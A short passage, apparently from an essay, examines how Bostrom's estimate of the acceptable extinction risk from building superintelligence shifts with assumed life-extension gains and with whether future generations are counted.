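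Bostrom's conclusion depends heavily on how much longer people would live with superintelligence. If they would gain only 10 years on top of the 40 they already expect, the highest acceptable risk falls from 97 to 20 per cent. The conclusion also depends on leaving out future generations. If their lives count too, extinction is a far greater loss, and a long delay may be worthwhile even if it lowers the risk only slightly.
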